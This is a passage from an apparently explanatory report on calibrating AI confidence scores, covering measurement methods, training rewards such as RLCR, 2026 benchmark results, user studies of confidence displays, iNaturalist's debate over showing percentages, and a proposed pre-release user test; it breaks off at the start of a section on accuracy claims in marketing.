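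Both versions measure how predictable the wording was, and they work badly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities even if the reasoning was wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.36 for this kind of score on a set of factual questions.

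A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence, with a prompt such as "Answer the question and give the chance, from 0 to 100, that you are right." The reply might be "Canberra, 95". This works with any model and almost any question. But the 95 is itself generated text, and it can change with the wording of the prompt.

Sampling takes more computation. A program asks the same question ten times and groups the answers that agree in meaning. If seven answers name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the score for Canberra is 70%. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, expresses the spread of the groups as one number. In its simplest form it is

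H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.80 for the Canberra example and 2.3 for ten different answers. The program that does the grouping can make mistakes of its own.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives one example where sampling helps and one where it fails. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement would have warned a user. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so at least one wrong answer came up at least five times, giving it a score of 50% or more.

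Outsiders can't always obtain token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how its programming interface returned the logarithm of each token's probability, along with those of a few of the most likely alternatives. In a 2026 thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a different user reports getting them from those models by switching reasoning off, but not when requesting the answer in a fixed data format. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older 2.5 Flash does. These are users' reports, and both companies have since released newer models. Anyone who can't get token probabilities has to rely on stated and sampled confidence.

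### How training changes calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using log loss as the penalty, as they do for image classifiers. Kalai and colleagues show why log loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gave too much probability to a whole group of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, so training should correct the error. Log loss can make image networks overconfident once they classify nearly all their training pictures correctly, but no language model predicts text that well.

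Calibration at this stage does not prevent false statements. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's expected error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model is expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then its output no longer matches the text it learned from.

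Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that this stage can harm calibration. Before this training, the model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions agreed well with the share it got right, but they agreed less well afterwards. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. They also cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

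For some models trained on human ratings, stated confidence is better calibrated than the token probabilities. A developer who measures the calibration of one cannot assume that the result holds for the other.

### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of the 30 right and scores 76, but also makes 24 false statements. The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

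They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
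|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, apparently by mistake, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. With a penalty of one point, the guessing model above would score 52 and the cautious one would still score 70.

A tester could also repeat the questions with several confidence targets. If a model answers a question at a target of 75% but declines at 90%, its behaviour implies a confidence between the two. The tester can then check whether the model's error rates fit the targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

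The arithmetic correctly shows that, under ordinary grading, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. The claim that this grading is a main reason why false statements persist is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under the two grading schemes, and developers can train with rewards that differ from the scoring in public benchmarks.

### Adding calibration to the training reward

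Damani and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did compare two rewards. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The MIT method, called RLCR, also has the model state a confidence q, and subtracts the Brier score for that answer:

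reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

A model gains nothing under this reward by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the model could do better by being wrong on purpose. A deliberate error at 0% confidence would receive a reward of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of −0.19.

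The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, usual reward | ECE, RLCR |
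|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The model trained with the usual reward was right on 63% of HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated a number. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the usual reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the new reward mattered much more than the prompt.

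An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A separate model trained to grade the answers did about as well on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.10, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it required running two models. Damani and colleagues used one small model and questions whose answers a program could check. They did not test RLCR on advice or essays, for which no such check exists.

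### Results for models released in 2026

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues published *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best of the 15 models, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

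The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because Gemini tied with Claude to three decimal places and the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The five models that did worse than random guessing are better evidence, since several of them were reasonably accurate.

The same models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, reports a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This measure squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the company's figures for February 2026. The last column below shows the error each model would have had if it had always stated 100%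 confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |

Some of this error may come from mistakes in the exam's answer key. An outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key looks overconfident. But mistakes in the key cannot account for errors of 46% to 50% across the whole exam.

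Results also vary with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in proofs. At the highest stated level of confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading values from pictures of charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8%, but its accuracy was 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89.3% and an accuracy of 97.1%.

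A single calibration figure for a model therefore means little unless readers know which test produced it. The same is true of accuracy figures in advertising, which a later section covers in discussing a draft statement by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Developers seldom publish either kind of calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Hu and colleagues found none in the reports they surveyed for major models released after GPT-4. Neither survey extends beyond GPT-5.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, so newer reports may differ.

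### When a model judges compliance

Developers also use language models to grade the output of other models, and a grader's confidence could show which verdicts a person should check. *PENUMBRA* (Rhodes, October 2026) tested this with replies written to comply with eleven rules for an AI financial adviser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 99 replies in three groups: clearly compliant, compliant but heavily hedged, and as close to a violation as possible while still compliant. GPT-5.4 removed those it judged to break the rules, which left 77. Both models then judged the remaining replies and stated their confidence.

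| Replies | Mean confidence | Replies on which the two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.935 | 0% |
| Hedged | 0.929 | 3.2% |
| Borderline | 0.928 | 9.1% |

Confidence was almost the same for all three groups, and 97% of the scores were 0.9 or higher. The scores were not necessarily too high, since all the replies were meant to comply and had passed the screening, so most of the verdicts may well have been right. But like the classifier's 80% for every photograph, the scores did not help to find the difficult cases.

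The evidence that disagreement increases with difficulty is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with groups of 24, 31 and 22 replies, in which the two models disagreed on none, one and two respectively. With a revised set of checklists, they disagreed on one, three and three. The trend was in the same direction both times, but a few different verdicts could have reversed it. No people judged the replies, so the test doesn't show whether the models disagreed where human experts would. A developer could still send disagreements to a person as an inexpensive first check, but this would miss mistakes on which both models agree.

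### Four kinds of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues argue that miscalibration covers much more than misplaced confidence in facts. They distinguish four kinds of miscalibration by what a model's output should match.

| Kind | What should match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Outputs and a distribution specified in the prompt | GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
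| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of outputs and the range of valid answers | Stories about Black characters repeat a few stereotyped slang words |
| Metacognitive | A model's assessment of its ability and its actual performance | A model uses about a thousand tokens to work out 2 + 3 |

The usual calibration measures test only the semantic kind. The others need their own measures, and for some the correct target is disputed. For example, anyone can count how often a model says "7", but there is no agreed standard for how varied a collection of stories should be. Hu and colleagues argue that all four kinds share a root, the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty accurately, and that separate remedies treat only the symptoms, though critics could see these as separate problems that need separate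 remedies. Hu and colleagues do not claim that miscalibration is the only cause of these failures or that one solution would fix all four. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but fixing one kind may not improve the others.

They also reject the idea that calibration will improve by itself as models advance, citing a study in which models of 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than much smaller ones. But in *ConfidenceBench*, the larger model in each generation consistently had the better Brier score. The two results are compatible, because the study measured how errors build up as a model generates text, while a larger model can get a better Brier score just by answering more questions correctly.

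They mainly recommend that every benchmark report calibration beside accuracy, and that developers resume publishing calibration curves like those OpenAI published for GPT-4. They also want training methods that preserve uncertainty, and confidence estimates that businesses using a model can rely on to decide when it should search, ask a question or call in a person. The user need not see every estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise want a calibration column on leaderboards. Reporting calibration would take little extra work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, since a tester needs only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer.

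### Long answers and agents

For longer text, a program can split an answer into factual claims and give each one a confidence score. A score of 90% beside a date would mean that about 90% of claims with that score are true. To test this, someone has to check a large sample of claims, and both the splitting and the checking can introduce errors. Claim scores also do not measure what an answer leaves out. For example, a summary of a contract could contain only true statements and still omit the most important clause.

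Advice, stories and many summaries have no single right answer, so "80% confident" means nothing until someone defines success. A law firm might count a summary as successful if a senior lawyer accepts it without changes. It could then record senior lawyers' decisions on several hundred summaries and test the scores in the usual way. The result would apply to that firm's documents and standards. Without such a definition, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" may still influence readers, as user studies in the next section show, but nobody can check whether it was justified.

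With an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, it may also be unclear which step a confidence score refers to. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds only about 60% of the time. Sánchez gave six agents 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three attempts at each. The agents' stated confidence did not always reveal their wrong answers. With only the relevant files, they were right 83% to 89% of the time. Adding irrelevant files lowered the accuracy of all six, which then ranged from 38% to 71% on the questions that required five linked look-ups. There were only seven such questions, and an audit of the grading program found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the program marked answers.

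Sánchez proposes that agents supply "receipts" that trace each claim to a supporting file. The person who signs off a loan or an investment can check a receipt, but not a confidence score, before signing. However, checking takes time, and a receipt does not show that the agent found every relevant file. Calibrated scores could help the person choose which receipts to check first.

Hu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of agents report calibration for the final outcome, such as whether a program passed its tests. This is practical wherever success is clearly defined. It is less useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, because a score for the finished task comes too late. The agent would need a reliable confidence score before each such action, and researchers have not yet settled how to define or test calibration for intermediate steps.

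## How people use the confidence figures they are shown

Even a confidence score that perfectly matches a system's results may not help the people who see it, because they may ignore it, misread it or have no better answer of their own. Researchers usually test this by asking people to make a decision, showing them a system's answer with or without a score, and letting them change their minds. Most participants in these experiments were paid members of the public, and several of the experiments were small.

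### Why accurate scores may not improve decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions and could replace their own answer with a model's. They gained five cents for each right final answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a figure that closely matched its actual accuracy.

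Participants who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer more often when the score was above 80%, while those who did not see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even when participants had to decide whether to hand over a decision before seeing the model's answer. They did not significantly improve final accuracy.

One study suggests that the same cases were hard for its participants and for the model. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low confidence score encouraged participants to rely on their own judgement, even though their judgement was no better than the model's in those cases.

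Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Someone who always accepts its answer is right 75% of the time. With a confidence score that separates the two kinds of case, they could accept the model's answers on the easy cases and decide the hard ones themselves. If they are right on 70% of the hard cases, their overall accuracy rises to 80%. If they are right on only 55%, it falls to 72.5%, even though the score is accurate.

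Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also told some participants that they knew a useful fact the model lacked, the person's marital status, but this made no clear difference. In a second experiment, a chart showing how each characteristic had affected the prediction did not help the nine people who saw it judge when to trust the model. The main experiment compared 36 people who saw scores with 36 who did not, too few to reliably detect a gain of a few percentage points.

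Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested 302 people from 41 countries, most of them doctors, on photographs of skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% without help to 77.0% when they saw a model's probability for each possible diagnosis. The least experienced gained the most, but deliberately faulty output misled even experts. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from seeing the probabilities rather than just the model's answer.

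People may also believe a score without acting on it. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They saw a model's prediction and confidence for each of 40 cases. They also learned the model's accuracy in earlier tests and, later, its accuracy in the experiment itself.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, high confidence made participants more likely to believe a prediction was right but did not reliably make them follow it. Before participants had seen any results, confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in belief but less than 1% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer, according to the supplementary figures. The model's accuracy, especially the accuracy participants had observed, had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

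The income experiment may have found a stronger effect because of its design. Each participant saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare cases. In the dating experiment, the model's general level of confidence differed between groups of participants, so each person had less reason to treat some cases differently from others.

People who are influenced by the accuracy they observe can be misled when they have seen only a few cases. If a model is right about 70% of the time, its observed accuracy over 20 cases has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Explaining an accuracy figure better may not help much. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand the figure but did not necessarily improve their decisions.

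People can also rely on a system too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and finally an explanation. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy to only 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they had become more confident. The more confident they were at the start, the less often they accepted an answer that contradicted their own. The reported statistics imply that there were only 27 participants, but the gap between 50% and 76% is large.

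### Whether people notice calibration

None of those experiments compared calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, with one study on rain forecasts and one on loans. They trained a neural network for each task and corrected its scores with isotonic regression, which cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

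They also tried a second adjustment, based on prospect theory, a description of how people weigh risks. According to the theory, people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the setting the researchers used, someone told 90% would act as if the chance were 79%. They therefore displayed more extreme numbers, which they expected people to treat as the true ones. Their formula gives these results:

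| Calibrated probability | Number displayed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The last figure is partly due to the formula, which only approximates the adjustment the theory implies. An exact calculation would turn 90% into 97%.

Each participant saw one of five versions: the network's original scores, the calibrated scores, the original scores with the prospect-theory adjustment, the calibrated scores with that adjustment, or a control. The control used the same kind of numbers as the calibrated and adjusted version but paired them with random outcomes.

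In the rain study, 150 people took part, 30 for each version. Each considered 20 hypothetical days with an outdoor activity planned. They saw the chance of rain, rated how likely they were to cancel on a five-point scale, learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system. In the loan study, 175 people took part, 35 for each version. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They received bonuses for good decisions and penalties for bad ones.

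Stated trust was lowest for the control version and did not differ significantly among the other four. Calibration alone also made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. In both studies, decisions followed the predictions most closely with the calibrated and adjusted version. Adjusting the uncalibrated scores also helped in the rain study but hardly helped in the loan study, although the difference between the two adjusted versions there was not statistically significant.

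These results leave open whether calibration is useful to people. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings, a measure of whether people were more likely to cancel when the forecast was higher. Isotonic regression keeps scores in nearly the same order, so it would have little effect on that correlation even if it prevented some bad decisions. The second adjustment changes the spacing of the numbers, which can alter a correlation by itself. A more direct test would have counted how often participants cancelled on wet days and went out on dry ones.

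People may notice a larger difference in calibration more easily. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a program that sorted images. They did better with a calibrated model than with one that was highly confident even when it was wrong. Barbosa and colleagues (2022) showed people class probabilities beside the labels for animal photographs, some of them ambiguous. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, the probabilities did not significantly help people decide when to trust the model, and in some cases made them more sceptical.

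### The argument for overstating confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a system might help them by overstating its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale between two options, then saw advice on the same scale and could move their marker.

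The researchers collected data from 246 people, who changed their answers after about half of the advice they received. They used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting display raised the confidence shown for all the advice and set a high minimum, but never changed which option the advice favoured.

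They then recruited 50 people for each task and gave each person either the original advice or the overstated version. Accuracy improved more with the overstated version on nearly every task. In a repeat with British participants, the overstated version added 8.5 percentage points to accuracy for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The "AI" advice was really the average of earlier participants' answers, which made it much more accurate than most individuals. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while participants were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing ordinary advice, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to help. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, or tasks on which people usually do better than the system. In those cases, the same change could lead people to give up correct answers. The researchers' model predicts that people are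 most likely to revise an answer after confident but wrong advice, because such advice usually contradicts a correct answer.

The experiment was also too short to show how people adapt. Someone who uses a product for months may notice that answers marked 94% are wrong one time in five. Since observed accuracy strongly affects trust, that person might then discount all the product's scores, including the ones that deserve attention.

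Even if the benefit lasted, the displayed number would be false. A doctor who saw 94% instead of 80% might tell a patient that the chance of error was about one in 17 when it was really one in five, and the patient's consent would then rest on a wrong figure. Because the size of the adjustment comes from averages and people differ, a developer could not be sure that 94% would give this patient a more accurate impression than a true 80%, even if patients tend to underestimate the true figure. Someone may also copy the number into a medical record or compare it with another test, where it would be wrong whatever impression it gave the patient.

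A legal duty to report true figures would rule out this kind of adjustment, unless perhaps the product also showed the original score. An auditor who compared the scores with results would find a gap of 14 points at that level. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

Their result still gives good reason to question whether users will respond sensibly to an accurate score. A developer who finds that people reject too much good advice can tell them so. The display could read "80%", followed by "Users who overrule answers like this are usually wrong", if tests have shown this. This keeps the score accurate and gives the user a reason to act on it.

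### Choosing a format

Google PAIR's design guidance, *Explainability + Trust*, advises teams to test whether a confidence display helps before deciding what it should look like. It suggests leaving the score out if it would not affect what the user does, or if it could mislead people who know little about probability. Few users would know what to do differently at 87% than at 85.8%. The guidance draws on dozens of Google's own user studies, but most of their details are proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is for each recommendation.

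| Format | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 80% | Anyone can check it against results | Users may not know whether 80% is high |
| Count | Right 8 times in 10 on similar cases | Explains what the number means | Users may not know which cases count as similar |
| Band | High: accept. Medium: check | Connects confidence to an action | Nearly equal scores can fall in different bands |
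| Words | Probably a fox | Quick to read | People understand "probably" differently |
| Ranked list | Fox, dog, cat | Encourages users to compare | Even the best of several bad answers comes first |
| Warning | No data on street lighting | Gives a specific reason for caution | Users may ignore it if it appears too often |

When a product shows confidence in bands, Google PAIR recommends telling users what to do at each level, which also forces the team to justify its cut-offs. Its example of a good warning comes from a running app, which tells users that its routes do not take street lighting into account rather than telling them to be careful on an evening run. A runner who knows the area can supply the missing information.

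One of the guide's suggested sentences, "This app categorizes images with 80% confidence on average," could easily lead users to confuse confidence with accuracy. Most would probably take it to mean that the app is right 80% of the time, but an overconfident app could average 80% confidence and be right only 65% of the time.

Low-confidence warnings can improve people's opinion of a system without improving their decisions. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked people to monitor image classifiers that performed badly. When a classifier gave low confidence to images it had not learned to classify, participants had a higher opinion of how it worked, but they also decided faster and performed worse on the task.

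Prediction sets, which list several possible answers, can improve decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with such sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often. The benefit seems to depend on the image. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Dongping Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the sets were no better than a single answer or a fixed-length list for easy images, but had some advantage for images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short.

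The wording of a language model's answer acts as a confidence display, even if nobody designed it as one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the certainty they expressed matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cautious wording can therefore be useful if it varies with the chance of error.

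### Reporting uncertainty to senior officials

Some readers never see a system's output directly. Intelligence analysts combine many sources and summarise them for ministers and senior officials, who have little time and varying technical knowledge. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examined how analysts should describe AI's uncertainty in such summaries. The study included interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election using invented output from a classifier.

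The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources, and all were uneasy about results they could not interpret. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain causes. A minority wanted details such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. These people led the discussion, and others had trouble following it. One participant said, "I know so little about AI".

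Hughes and colleagues recommend giving each reader only as much detail as they need. Analysts would receive the full error rates and information about the training data. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". They would use that rating to help choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick, the British intelligence community's standard list, in which "likely" means a chance of 55% to 75%. Officials would read a plain summary and could ask for a technical annex.

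The standard list should stop analysts from using words such as "likely" to mean different things, which is a common problem. A single rating is riskier because an accurate but inconsistent model might receive the same rating as a consistently mediocre one, and an official might want to treat the two differently. The researchers did not test whether the rating improves decisions. Their exercise involved only 16 people, who knew they were being watched and might have been more cautious than usual.

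### The iNaturalist debate

iNaturalist is a website and app on which people post photographs of wild plants and animals and help one another identify them. A computer vision model suggests species. For years the website ranked these suggestions without numbers, under headings such as "We're pretty sure it's in this genus". In a forum discussion from 2019, *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*, one user asked for percentages, and others replied that beginners would take 75% as good odds.

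Some objections were about what the score could mean. One user gave the example of *Astragalus*, a large group of plants. The model might give 75% to one of 40 species it had learned, but it could not suggest any of the 1,600 others, even if one of them was correct. Ken-ichi, a member of iNaturalist's staff, wrote in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that colleagues had described the score as suitable mainly for ordering suggestions. The staff left it out because people would be too tempted to treat it as confidence and rely on it over their own judgement.

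Supporters of the idea replied that a ranked list without scores can mislead people too. One contributor to the 2019 thread posted the hidden scores for several photographs of ants. For one that the community had identified as a red imported fire ant, the first suggestion was a different genus with a score of 50, and the right species was not among the eight suggestions. The system gave "ants" a score of 100. A user who saw both numbers could sensibly have recorded the insect as an ant and left the species to someone else. The scores were less helpful for a carpenter ant, where the first suggestion was the wrong species with a score of 64.3 and the right one had a score of 7.

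iNaturalist later tried other formats. A newer app displayed a scale of one to five dots, but one user complained that nearly every species received one dot and every broader group five, because of a fault in the underlying scores. A simpler display had not made the scores any more reliable.

By 2025 the iPhone app displayed percentages to one decimal place. In *Iphone app AI percentages*, a user wondered whether the numbers were random and listed 11 of them, from 69.6% to 99.8%. Another user explained that the app combines visual similarity with location and scales the scores for all species so that they add up to 100%. Ten of the 11 suggestions (91%) were right, and their average score was 92%. A calibrated system would produce a match like this, but 11 cases are far too few to show that the app's scores are calibrated.

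At least some iNaturalist users like the percentages. In 2026, bocelen asked for them on Android in *Feature parity request* and wrote that their absence had become a factor in choosing a new phone. Another user there asked whether nine out of ten suggestions marked 90% would be right. iNaturalist could answer this by comparing its scores with expert identifications and publishing the result beside the feature.

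The British recording service iRecord displays its three highest-scoring suggestions. The Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* warns that it is risky to read a score as the probability that an identification is correct, partly because the models were trained on many pictures of some species and very few of others. The warning is honest, but it doesn't tell users what the score does mean. Police officers had the same difficulty when they treated a similarity score as proof of identity, and the consequences were much worse.

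A participant in the 2019 debate suggested that iNaturalist settle it by showing scores to randomly chosen users and comparing the accuracy of their identifications with everyone else's. Any product team could run the same experiment.

### A test to run before release

The team should first check that the scores are calibrated, since it would learn little about how people use calibrated scores from a test with poorly calibrated ones. It can then test the display in five steps.

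1. Recruit people who will really use the product, and choose several hundred cases with known answers. The cases should include confident mistakes and inputs unlike the training data.
2. Assign each person at random to one version: the system's answer alone, the answer with a percentage, or the answer with another format, such as a band and a recommended action.
3. Ask for a decision before and after the person sees the system's answer, and record how long it takes.
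4. Count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.
5. Ask what the display means. For example, "Of 100 answers marked 80%, how many would you expect to be right?"

The fourth step matters because overall accuracy can hide a harmful effect. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 800 of them correctly, and the test produces these results.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
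|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 640 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 72% |
| Percentage | 720 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 78% |
| Band with action | 680 (85%) | 80 (40%) | 80% |

Both displays improve accuracy, but the percentage has made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, while the band has helped them reject wrong ones. If a wrong answer could injure someone, the team should not release the percentage on the basis of its 78%. Trust ratings would not reveal this difference, and Nizri and colleagues found that these ratings hardly changed even when behaviour did.

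The test also has to be large enough. A team needs about 1,250 independent decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 40 decisions and results from the same person are slightly correlated (0.05), the team needs about 90 people per version, three times as many as in the rain study.

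Before the test starts, the team should write down which result would justify releasing the display, including the largest rise it would tolerate in users accepting wrong answers. It should repeat the measurement with real users after a few months, when they have seen the system make mistakes and may trust the scores more or less than they did at first.

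## Stating accuracy and training data in product marketing

A seller who advertises a classifier as "98% accurate" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to check the figure. The test might have used 50 easy cases or 5,000 hard ones, and the seller might have picked them after seeing the results. Stating the number of cases, their difficulty and how they were chosen takes only a few more sentences. In the United States, it also lowers the seller's legal risk, since regulators have acted against several companies for performance claims the companies could not support.

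### Turning "98%" into a claim that buyers can check

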